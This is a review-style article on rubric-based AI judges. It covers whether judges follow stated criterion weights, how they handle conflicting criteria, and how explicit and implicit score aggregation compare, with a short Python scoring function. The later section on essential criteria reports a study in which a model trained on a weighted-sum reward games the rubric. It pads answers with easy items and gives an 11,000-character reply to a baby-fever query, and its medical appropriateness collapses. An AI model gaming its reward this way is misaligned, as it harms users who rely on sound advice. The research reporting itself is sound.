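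The judges understood the policies. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels 1 and 2 but kept the definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the original labels. Most judges also perfectly applied an absurd policy that defined only ball sports as unsafe. The exceptions included the Claude models, which got 15 to 45% of the items wrong when the requests were dangerous in the ordinary sense.

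Judges may not resist unusual weights in the same way, for instance in a rubric for medical answers that gives style 80%. Developers train models heavily to recognize dangerous requests and may want them to resist instructions to call such requests safe. Models have probably had no comparable training to keep a particular balance between clarity and style. A weight test should still include some weights that go against the judge's habits, because only those show whether it follows the prompt. The test could easily add neutral names for the criteria, to see whether they make the judge more responsive to weights as well.

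### A weighting procedure in the prompt

Xie, Gwizdz and Feng (2025), in *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step*, tried to correct a judge's priorities by describing them in more detail. They evaluated answers to questions about the documentation of Databricks, a software company. A judge might reject an answer for leaving out a release date, even though the user only wanted to know how a feature worked.

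Their prompt tells the judge to compare each answer with a model answer and distinguishes three kinds of facts. Critical facts answer the question directly and supporting facts add useful context; an answer must include both. Trivial facts are optional. The judge then returns the number of facts missed of each kind, followed by a final score from 0 to 1 and an explanation.

Before this step, a version of GPT-4o customized for the dataset judged the 192 answers with an ordinary prompt and agreed with people 85.9% of the time. Five other judges then evaluated the same answers with the new prompt. Their agreement with people ranged from 88.5% for GPT-4o mini to 95.8% for Mixtral-8x7B and averaged 92.3%. That average is 6.4 percentage points higher than the customized GPT-4o's rate, a difference of about 12 answers.

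It is unclear whether the weighting caused the gain, because Xie and colleagues report no judge that used both prompts. The improvement could come from the difference in models or from the output format, since a judge that has written down how many critical facts are missing can use that number when it writes the score. A fair comparison would run the same model with both prompts, and with a third prompt that requires the counts but leaves out importance.

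The procedure is also simpler than a weighted sum, with no numerical weights and no formula connecting the counts to the final score. Critical and supporting facts are both compulsory, so in practice the prompt gives those two classes equal importance and the third none. That may be enough for someone whose main problem is a judge that penalizes trivial omissions. But the result doesn't show that a judge can distinguish a 50% weight from a 30% weight, and Xie and colleagues didn't change the priorities to see whether the scores would change accordingly.

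### Numerical weights and the models of 2026

No published study appears to have varied the numerical weights in a current judge's prompt, with or without reasoning, and compared the scores with the weighted sum. Cao and colleagues compared six-criterion rubrics to refitted weights, but those rubrics contained no percentages. Kim and colleagues and Alloula and colleagues changed other parts of the rubric in their experiments.

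The closest test with numerical weights involved writing rather than judging. *MATO* (2026), a paper on adapting a model's answers to several preferences at once, varied the weight of helpfulness against humor from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. Some of the methods it compared put these weights in the prompt. Their answers were good, but the balance between helpfulness and humor didn't shift evenly as the weights changed. *MATO* suggests that a single prompt makes it hard for the model to capture how important each preference is. Its own method gave much better control by handling the preferences separately and using code to combine their effects on each token according to the target weights. This closely resembles explicit aggregation, but a model that is poor at writing something 40% humorous can still be able to multiply a score by 0.4.

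Current judges may do better than the two in BioRubric, at least when they can reason. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning nearly eliminated violations of an explicit rule for conflicting criteria when the judge received the criterion scores. GPT-6.1-sol followed the rule in all 400 conflicts even when it had to read the texts. A weighted sum is also an explicit rule, and a judge that reasons can write down the criterion scores, multiply and add. For such a judge, r should be close to 1, provided it treats the percentages as a formula.

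That condition may be the weak point, because a judge can treat "accuracy 50%" as general advice and never compute a sum. A sentence such as "The overall score is the weighted sum of the criterion scores" would remove the ambiguity. A test of a current judge should run with and without reasoning, and with and without that sentence. With 40 essays and five weights, the four combinations require 800 scores. If r rises toward 1 only when the sentence is present, the judge can apply the weights but needs the explicit instruction. If r stays low even with the sentence, the judge is not reliable at weighting.

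## What judges do when the rubric does not settle a conflict

A rubric with weights of 50/30/20 settles every comparison except an exact tie, because the criterion scores determine each weighted sum. Many rubrics have no weights, or identify only the most important criterion. If one essay is more accurate and another is better written, such a rubric may not determine which is better, so a judge that picks a winner has to apply its own trade-off between accuracy and writing quality.

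### When a rubric determines a winner

Let xⱼ be text A's score on criterion j minus text B's. Under weights w, A leads by

D(w) = Σ wⱼxⱼ

W is the set of all weightings the rubric permits, which could be a single list of numbers, every weighting that fits the phrase "accuracy matters most", or all positive weights. If the smallest and largest values of D(w) over W are both positive, A wins under every permitted weighting, and if both are negative, B does. If the interval between them includes zero, the rubric doesn't determine a winner. When the conditions on the weights are linear, linear programming finds both values.

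Pan and colleagues illustrate this with two answers to a question about getting to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric permits every weighting between these two:

| Criterion | Only answer to pass | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives two ways to travel | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
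| Says what the trip costs | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Settles on a single option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Is no longer than 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting and loses by the same margin under the second. The difference between A's score and the other answer's score can therefore range from −0.40 to +0.40, so a judge that picks either answer goes beyond the rubric.

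The test comes from decision analysis. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) credits Greco and colleagues (2008) with distinguishing necessary preferences, which hold under every permitted way of valuing the options, from possible preferences, which hold under at least one.

The wording of a rubric can decide which kind applies. The accurate essay from the first section scored 5, 3 and 3, and the polished one 2, 5 and 5. If accuracy has weight a, the accurate essay leads by 3a − 2(1 − a) = 5a − 2. If the rubric gives accuracy at least half the weight, the lead is between 0.5 and 3, so the accurate essay wins. If the rubric only ranks accuracy as the most important of the three criteria, a can be barely above one third. The lead can then be as low as about −0.33, so either essay can win.

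A single overall score has the same problem. If the rubric gives no weights, any score from 2 to 5 for the polished essay is an average of its criterion scores under some choice of weights.

If the rubric allows any combination of positive weights, it determines a winner only when one text is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. Analysts call this dominance. Otherwise, the texts are equal on all criteria or the criteria conflict.

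### Winners picked against an explicit rule

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to see how judges handle conflicts. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to 700 simple tasks, such as addition and unit conversion. Each answer passes or fails each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, length and use of a required word. Software generated the answers and checked them, so the criterion results are exact. In one pair, both answers correctly name 66 as larger than 11, but A exceeds the word limit and B leaves out a required fact.

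In the main test, the judges saw only the results, such as "same, A only, same, B only, same". Under the prompt's rules, they had to pick an answer if it had an advantage and the other had none, return "equal" if all five entries were the same, and return "underdetermined" if each answer had an advantage. They could not use weights, priorities or majority votes. The correct response to a conflict was therefore "underdetermined", whereas in BioRubric the weights settled each choice.

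Six open-weight models without reasoning handled all 2,566 cases of dominance and all 289 equal pairs correctly. They still picked winners in many of the 1,345 conflicts. Pan and colleagues then swapped the answers and ran every pair again:

| Judge | Winner picked, original order | Same answer picked in both orders | First answer picked in both orders | Winner picked in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
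| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81.1%) | 176 | 766 | 319 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (25.7%) | 72 | 78 | 396 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22.4%) | 165 | 0 | 272 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (17.6%) | 62 | 11 | 335 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10.4%) | 102 | 0 | 82 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (8.8%) | 0 | 0 | 248 |

About three quarters of the 2,233 winners picked in the original order did not hold when the answers were swapped. The 577 that held all went to the answer ahead on more criteria, even though the prompt had prohibited deciding by majority. No single criterion explains these choices, since the best of the five matched only 441. None of the 577 came from the 518 conflicts in which each answer led on the same number of criteria. Even Mistral, which had no choices that held, picked a winner only when the answer ahead on more criteria came first.

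The 577 choices cover only 282 different pairs, because all six judges were given the same conflicts. The choices also don't prove that the judges counted the entries on each side. In a four-to-one conflict, a judge that missed the one opposing entry would find dominance and pick the same winner.

Pan and colleagues also tested the judges with a prompt that had no such rule. They showed them the full answers, asked which was better overall and allowed a tie. On a subset of 849 conflicts, the judges named a winner 96.6% to 100% of the time. Naming a winner broke no instruction in this test, but the prompt is closer to how people usually prompt judges.

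### What reasoning changes

To measure the effect of reasoning, Pan and colleagues gave three models all 243 possible patterns of five results, in both orders, in three notations and with three random seeds. With reasoning on, the models picked a winner in 2 of the 9,720 judgments where results conflicted, and they got the other 3,402 judgments right. In one violation, the model overlooked an entry, and in the other, it recognized a four-to-one conflict but went with the majority anyway.

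With reasoning off, the same models picked a winner in 21.3% of the conflicts. The rate also varied with notation: without reasoning, Qwen3-8B picked a winner in 79.0% of conflicts written as a list of labels and in 7.8% of those written as a table of criteria.

The task is harder when the judge has to work out the criterion results itself from the answers. On 200 conflicting pairs, each shown in both orders, Qwen3-8B broke the rule 84 times out of 400 with reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B broke it 31 times, and GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest judge in the study, never broke it.

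Pan and colleagues then removed the rule. They asked GPT-6.1-sol to compare the same answers on each criterion and give an overall verdict. It could answer "underdetermined" and explain itself. It now picked a winner in 176 of the 400 conflicts. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all conflicts), it didn't state the trade-off behind its choice. GPT-6.1-sol reported a conflict between the criteria every time, so misreading doesn't explain the choices.

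GPT-6.1-sol's choices also followed the number of criteria favoring each answer. When one answer led on more criteria, the model picked a winner in 166 of 228 cases, always choosing that answer. When the criteria were evenly split, it picked a winner in only 10 of 172. It chose more often as the majority grew, from 66% of conflicts at two to one to 96% at four to one. This is better evidence of counting than the smaller models' results, because GPT-6.1-sol had listed the opposing criterion before it chose.

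The 29.8% figure measures missing explanations, but the prompt made explanations optional, and a judge told to state its trade-off might well do so. The output format also changed along with the rule. GPT-6.1-sol usually explained itself without being told to on more realistic material from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. It picked a winner in 36 of the 37 conflicts it recognized there, and stated its trade-off in 29 of them.

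An explicit rule against picking a winner when criteria conflict doesn't help if the judge's own criterion results show no conflict. In 23 MultiPref pairs, all four raters agreed on which answer was ahead on each criterion, and different criteria favored different answers. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses, and three open-weight models that could reason did so in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. Each of these verdicts was correct given the judge's own criterion results, in which one answer dominated. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but the judges may simply have assessed the answers differently from the raters.

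Judges of images and text had similar trouble in an earlier test. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected 425 prompts with pairs of answers, mostly chosen because people preferred one answer on some criteria and the other answer on others. Judges considered one criterion at a time. The best got every criterion right for only 32.8% of the open-ended prompts and 53.2% of the reasoning problems. The models date from 2025, and the researchers had filtered out easy pairs, so current judges would score higher on ordinary material.

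### Counting criteria amounts to equal weighting

If each criterion can only favor A, favor B or favor neither, a judge that picks the answer favored by more criteria is giving every criterion the same weight. A concern's influence then depends on how many criteria the rubric's author wrote for it. If a rubric has k concerns with one criterion each, splitting one of them into m criteria raises its share of the weight from 1/k to m/(k + m − 1). For example, if the concerns are accuracy, clarity and style, splitting style into vocabulary, rhythm and tone raises its share from 33% to 60% and lowers accuracy's to 20%.

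Splitting one criterion into two can change which answer wins. The two campus answers each meet two criteria. If the rubric's author adds "uses a single sentence" as a separate criterion alongside the word limit, and B passes it, B leads three to two, even though nobody decided that brevity should count for more.

People who assign weights make a similar mistake. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives and varied how much detail described each one. Objectives received significantly more weight when they were described in more detail. Methods based on overall judgments reduced the effect somewhat. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training could prevent this bias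 in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. Most of the students avoided it, but for nearly all the local residents, an objective's total weight grew in proportion to the number of parts it was split into.

A rubric's author can prevent this by assigning weights to concerns before dividing them into criteria. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, fixes a weight for each category, so adding checks to a category splits its weight further without increasing it. This works when code does the arithmetic. However, *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) gives a reason not to merge every overlap. When a model writes criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, similar criteria from different roles may indicate that the concern is important. In that case, an explicit weight would express that importance more reliably than a longer list of criteria.

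No published test shows whether the number of criteria still affects judges' scores when the prompt states numerical weights. A test could replace one style criterion worth 20% with four worth 5% each. If a text deserves the same score on all four as it did on the original, its weighted sum stays the same. If its overall score moves toward its style score, the judge is giving weight to the number of criteria.

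### How people resolve the same conflicts

An undeclared trade-off can still match what people prefer. The best evidence comes from HUMAINE, a dataset that Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Participants in the US and the UK talked to two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice. They then compared the models on task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety, and named an overall winner or a tie.

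Pan and colleagues used fixed rules, rather than a language model, to judge 30,425 of these comparisons. The table shows how often participants chose as overall winner the model that, by their own count, had won fewer criteria. The last row follows from the study's totals.

| Criteria for each model | Comparisons | With an overall winner | Overall winner lost the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 23,732 | 22,437 | 0.9% |
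| Three to one | 756 | 723 | 3.9% |
| Two to one, one tied | 2,222 | 2,002 | 13.1% |

A majority rule therefore predicts people's choices well here, even when the criteria conflict. This may be partly because Petrova and colleagues derived the four criteria from a factor analysis of what drives users' preferences, which tends to separate overlapping concerns. In a rubric with three versions of the same criterion, a majority rule would count that criterion three times. A halo effect may also have contributed, since a participant who liked one model overall could have marked it ahead on most criteria.

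The interval test can express a trade-off declared as ranges of weights rather than exact values. Pan and colleagues let each of the four weights range from 0.2 to 0.4. In a three-to-one conflict, the majority leads by 1 − 2w, where w is the weight of the opposing criterion. This lead is always at least 0.2, so the majority wins. In a two-to-one conflict with one tie, the lead can fall to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, so the test does not determine a winner.

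A second version let trust and safety carry a weight of up to 0.55. If that criterion alone opposed the majority, the lead could be as low as −0.10, so 238 more comparisons had no determined winner. Participants had named an overall winner in 225 of them and sided with trust and safety in only 14. Agreement with users is evidence about users' priorities, which may differ from those of the rubric's author. Someone evaluating a medical assistant, for example, could reasonably reject the participants' trade-off. The conversations were also a poor test of safety. Participants saw no difference in trust and safety 65% of the time, perhaps because ordinary conversations seldom raise the issue.

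People also disagree about trade-offs. Four raters agreed about every criterion in 23 MultiPref conflicts, but in 7 of those, some preferred one answer overall and some preferred the other. A judge can't match all the raters in those seven cases, however well it reads the answers. In the 50 pairs without a conflict, raters who agreed about the criteria never preferred opposite answers overall.

Even when the criteria don't conflict, how often their scores agree with a rater's overall preference depends on who assigned the scores. Pan and colleagues took 2,707 MultiPref judgments in which the rater's own criterion scores and the average scores of the other three raters each had a dominant answer, though not always the same one. The rater's overall preference disagreed with the dominant answer 0.6% of the time under the rater's own scores and 28.8% of the time under the other raters' average.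 Using one other rater's scores instead of the average gave similar results on a smaller set of 2,175 judgments, so averaging was not the cause. Changing the weights can't correct these disagreements, because the dominant answer gets the higher total under any positive weights.

### When the user wants a decision

People who use a judge often need a winner, as when a developer keeps only the best of several candidate answers. A judge that keeps answering "underdetermined" is of little use to them. Participants in HUMAINE called only 10% of comparisons a tie overall, even though they called many ties on single criteria.

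A judge that declares a tie can discard real information about which text is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 gave equal scores to both texts in 3,662 pairs where a reference favored one. When asked to compare the texts directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports results for increasingly strict prompts meant to stop judges from favoring answers for their citations. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 called so many ties that its rate of correctly preferring a better plain answer fell by 98 percentage points.

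Both results concern pairs in which one text was better by the study's standard. They are a good reason to generally avoid prompts that encourage ties, but when the rubric does not settle a conflict, it does not determine a correct winner.

Forcing a choice in such cases can also mislead anyone who checks the judge against human ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a forced choice, where a rater picks one option, from a response set, where the rater marks every reasonable option. Two raters who both find "yes" and "no" reasonable may pick different answers when forced to choose one. When the researchers compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the model that looked best by the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one they selected after accounting for this ambiguity.

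The practical solution is to state the trade-off in the rubric beforehand, either as numerical weights or as a rule such as "if the criteria conflict, the more accurate text wins". Even "count the criteria equally" gives the judge a stated basis for choosing the text that wins on most criteria. If the judge returns a score for each criterion, code can apply the rule and record which verdicts depended on it.

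A rubric author who can't name the weights could infer limits on them from past choices, but this worked only moderately well. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier conflicts per MultiPref rater to narrow the range of permitted weights. The choices of 78 of the 80 raters were compatible with some weighting. The narrower ranges settled 110 more comparisons. The rater had an overall preference in 106 of these, and the predicted winner was wrong in 15.1% of those 106.

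## Adding up the criterion scores in code

With explicit aggregation, code applies the weights to the judge's criterion scores, so they take effect exactly as stated. That doesn't guarantee better grades.

### The sum, with penalties

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* uses this method for long research answers, with criterion scores from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present) and negative weights for faults. If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and sⱼ its score, the overall score is

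S = 100 × Σ wⱼsⱼ / (4 × the sum of the positive weights)

The denominator is what an answer earns if it scores 4 on every positive criterion and commits no faults. In the study's worked example, scores of 4 and 2 on criteria with weights 10 and 5 earn 50 of 60 units, and a score of 3 on a fault with weight −10 costs 30:

S = 100 × (50 − 30) / 60 = 33.3

Without the fault, the answer would score 83.3. The code is short:

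```python
def overall(scores, weights, top=4):
    possible = top * sum(w for w in weights if w > 0)
    earned = sum(w * s for w, s in zip(weights, scores))
    return 100 * earned / possible

overall([4, 2, 3], [10, 5, -10])   # 33.3
```

The scale has to start at 0, because on a scale from 1 to 5, an answer without a given fault would still score 1 for it and lose points. If the code records a missing score as 0, the answer fails a criterion that the judge skipped or, if the criterion penalizes a fault, avoids the penalty. *LLM Council* accepted a judgment only if it contained exactly one score for every criterion.

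Large penalties can make the total negative. *LLM Council* keeps negative totals, but the standard training reward described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) replaces them with 0. An answer with one serious fault and an answer with five may then get the same reward, so training can't favor the less harmful one.

Some graders avoid negative weights by rewording each fault as something to avoid. In the example, a score of 3 for committing the fault becomes a score of 1 for avoiding it. The total is now 100 × (50 + 10) / 100 = 60 instead of 33.3. If P is the total positive weight and N the total penalty weight, the new score is

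S′ = (P × S + 100 × N) / (P + N)

S′ rises steadily with S, so answers to the same question keep their order. But a blank answer now scores 40 instead of 0, because it doesn't contain the fault. Averages over many questions can also change, since some rubrics have more penalties than others.

### Explicit against implicit aggregation

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues used both methods to train the small model Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Its relative gains over a judge with no rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but these figures don't measure its advantage over a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weighted sums easier to control and interpret, but "brittle" and hard to tune.

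Besides the arithmetic, the two methods differed in the kind of score the judge gave. For the weighted sum, the judge gave pass/fail verdicts, and the researchers set the weights by hand. For the overall rating, the judge chose a number from 1 to 10, which allows partial credit.

Adding up the scores may also have rewarded some mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues gave "pitfall" criteria a weight of +0.9 and explain that these criteria are phrased positively, as in "avoids misinformation". But their instructions for generating rubrics require pitfalls to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which describes the fault itself. In their acidosis rubric, the pitfall is failing to mention the risks of correcting the patient's blood too quickly. If the criteria were summed in that form, an answer that omitted those risks earned credit. A judge reading the whole rubric would see the word "Pitfall"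 and could understand that the criterion describes a mistake.

The importance labels don't explain why implicit aggregation did well. In a follow-up on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the trained model scored 37.2% when the rubrics had labels, 38.8% when they didn't, and 34.9% when they contained only the essential criteria. Including the less important criteria therefore helped, but there is no sign that labeling them for the judge did.

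*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison by the research organization RAND, tested five grading methods with five models, none of which reasoned before answering. In the simplest method, the model received the whole rubric in one prompt and gave one score. Two methods used software to rewrite or optimize that prompt. The last two used explicit aggregation, one for rubrics that describe quality in general terms and one for lists of required items.

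The report's main result is that grading with the whole rubric in one prompt had an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baselines. The baselines were weaker models, GPT-4.1 nano and an older open model trained for grading, and they also used the whole rubric in one prompt. The difference therefore measures the benefit of a better model, not how a single prompt compares with explicit aggregation.

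The table shows the comparison with explicit aggregation for the general rubrics. The error is the average distance from the experts' scores, normalized to make different scales comparable and multiplied by 100. The first two columns cover school essays, and the last two cover answers to harmful requests.

| Judge | Essays, whole rubric | Essays, split and summed | Harmful requests, whole rubric | Harmful requests, split and summed |
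|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 |

Splitting the rubric gave a larger error in all ten cases, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4.1 on the essays. People without writing expertise had an error of 15.9 on a sample of the essays. All five models had a smaller error than that when given the whole rubric, but two exceeded 15.9 when the rubric was split.

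In this test, a language model divided each rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an optimizer chose the weights that gave the smallest error on 85 synthetic examples, so the test did not use stated weights. Dev and colleagues suspect that the chosen weights fitted the synthetic examples too closely to work on real ones.

The experts gave each essay one overall score from 1 to 6; they hadn't added up points either. For the harmful requests, three people each judged how far the answer had complied, and the researchers added up their verdicts. The test therefore measured how well a weighted sum can match people's overall judgments.

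The biology questions in the same report were closer to a points-based exam, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items. The judge checked each item in a separate call, and code added up the results. Compared with judging the whole rubric at once, this reduced the error of the three weaker models, from 26.3 to 15.5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 17.5 to 14.8 for GPT-4o mini and from 15.2 to 13.6 for GPT-4.1 mini. It raised the error of GPT-4.1 from 12.0 to 14.4 and that of GPT-4o from 13.1 to 14.6. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On a fourth set, in which AI agents tried to order DNA, checking items separately increased the error for all five models.

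### Why exact weighting can still grade worse

Let T be the grade a text deserves, o the grade it gets, xⱼ its correct criterion scores and x̂ⱼ the judge's scores. The error in the grade has three parts:

o − T = (o − Σ wⱼx̂ⱼ) + Σ wⱼ(x̂ⱼ − xⱼ) + (Σ wⱼxⱼ − T)

A final score can be wrong in three ways. It can depart from the weighted sum of the criterion scores, the judge can make mistakes on individual criteria, and the rubric can be one where even correct criterion scores don't add up to the grade the text deserves. Computing the weighted sum in code removes only the first kind of error.

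With implicit aggregation, the judge's departure from the weights can cancel some of the rubric's error. The polished but inaccurate essay has criterion scores of 2, 5 and 5 and a weighted sum of 3.5. Suppose the teacher who wrote the rubric would give it only 2.5, because an essay with wrong facts isn't worth much, however well it reads. If the judge returns 3.0, its grade is half a point below the weighted sum, but also half a point closer to the teacher's grade than the 3.5 computed in code.

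A grader has to decide whether following the weights matters more than matching an expert's overall opinion. If students have been promised 50/30/20, the weighted sum is the correct grade by definition, and only code guarantees it. If the weights are just an attempt to predict the expert's opinion, a judge that ignores them may predict it better, but it can just as easily predict it worse.

### When easy criteria make up for an essential one

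A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for clarity and style, but often not for an essential requirement.

In the acidosis rubric of Gunjal and colleagues, an answer can miss an essential criterion and still score 77%, although their instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one without which "the response is invalid". The rubric has two essential criteria with weight 5, three important ones with weights 4, 3 and 3, and an optional one with weight 2. One essential criterion is to recommend about 150 units of bicarbonate over the first four hours. An answer could calculate the full deficit of 780 units and explain that the patient should get only part of it at first, but never state the dose. It would miss only that criterion and earn 17 of 22 points. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in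 training, it would earn 81%.

Larger weights only partly solve this. With pass/fail criteria, a criterion outweighs all the others together only if it has more than half of the total weight, which at most one criterion can have. Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 let each of two essential criteria outweigh an optional one, but an answer that fails one essential criterion can still score 0.6. A rule in the code is simpler, such as one that caps the score at 0.4 if an answer fails any essential criterion.

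The problem gets worse in training, because the model can learn which points are easy to earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum as the reward, then measuring coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate, physician-written criteria about whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, such as clearly advising emergency care.

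Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

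Before any training, the researchers found the incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculating the reward. Naming one more specific item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy is to group the criteria so that, in the basic version, an answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. For example, suppose a model meets two easy criteria with probability 0.9 each and a hard one with probability 0.2, and each is weighted 1/3. With a plain sum, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 raises the expected reward by 0.033, so improving on the hard criterion is rewarded no more than improving on an easy one. If the three form a group and their results are independent, the expected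 reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2. Raising the hard criterion's probability by 0.1 then adds 0.081, while raising an easy one's by the same amount adds only 0.018.

The full method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each medical rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of care, rewrite each group as one description and add a failure clause. The clause names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent treatment. The judge then gives one verdict per group. The table compares rewards for the same model and questions:

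| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Neither changing the weights nor shortening the answers improved appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and implicit aggregation recovered slightly more. This comparison of explicit and implicit aggregation is cleaner than the one in *Rubrics as Rewards* because the wording of the criteria stayed the same, and it clearly favors implicit aggregation.

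But every trained model remained far below the untrained one on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up its groups, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. The effect of a weighted sum varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, where criteria tend to require a derivation rather than a mention, neither grouping the original criteria nor using one overall score recovered more than 3.2 points.

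These results are about a model trained to maximize its reward. When a grader scores a fixed set of essays, a weighted sum can still overrate an essay that fails an essential criterion, but no model is learning to exploit that error.

### When one criterion depends on another

Some criteria only make sense if the text meets another criterion. An answer shouldn't earn much credit for using evidence well if the evidence is false. A penalty for leaving out a medical warning should apply only to answers that give medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a sum includes the credit or penalty even though the condition for it isn't met.

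Their method, GEAR, has a language model list the dependencies in each rubric in advance. Code then reduces the score of a criterion whose condition probably isn't met. With one condition, the adjusted score is

q = p × (r + (1 − r) × λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the criterion, from 0 to 1, and r is the score for the condition. The number λ is the share of credit that remains when the condition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply without the condition. Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence, and correct facts are a strong prerequisite. If the facts score 0.9, the adjusted score is 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.83. If they score 0.1, it is 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.25, whereas a plain sum would count 0.9 in both cases.

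Lv and colleagues trained two small models with different versions of the sum and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Zero credit if the condition fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into the criteria, then a plain sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

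The third row is the most useful for most graders. Writing the condition into the criterion, as in "the facts are correct, and the answer uses them to support its argument", gave about half of the improvement without any new arithmetic.

Giving zero credit for criteria that depend on a failed condition did worse than a plain sum, probably because judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails one condition, the answer loses the credit for everything that depends on it. In 300 human-labeled cases, the zero-credit rule kept only 23% of the credit that answers deserved on dependent criteria, while GEAR kept 65%.

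This seems to conflict with ProRubric, which also requires several things at once and did better than a plain sum. The difference may be whether code or the judge combines the results. Suppose a judge is right about each of four criteria 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If code requires four separate positive verdicts, an answer that meets all four criteria passes only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. ProRubric's judge reads the whole group and gives a single verdict, so its mistakes don't necessarily compound in this way.

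The steps of a mathematical proof have the same kind of dependency. If a proof goes wrong in the first of seven one-point steps, a judge that checks each step separately can award 6 out of 7, even though the later steps rest on a false claim. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, accounted for this when they built 48 flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad by planting errors in correct proofs. They deducted more for errors in fundamental steps, and a gap in such a step typically lost points on other criteria too.

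They adopted this as a rule for building the test and didn't measure how much it affects judges, but the proofs were hard for judges to grade. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Two experts reached 0.76, while all 14 models in the main comparison scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and below 0.54 without them.

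### How much the choice of weights matters

Rubric writers often don't know what weights to assign. Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, derives the weights by having a language model compare every pair of criteria. The model judges each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times.

The results go into a table in which each entry compares the row's criterion with the column's. The entry is a fixed number α if the row's criterion matters more, 1/α if it matters less, and 1 if neither wins. With α = 2, and accuracy ahead of clarity and clarity ahead of style, the table is

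| | Accuracy | Clarity | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
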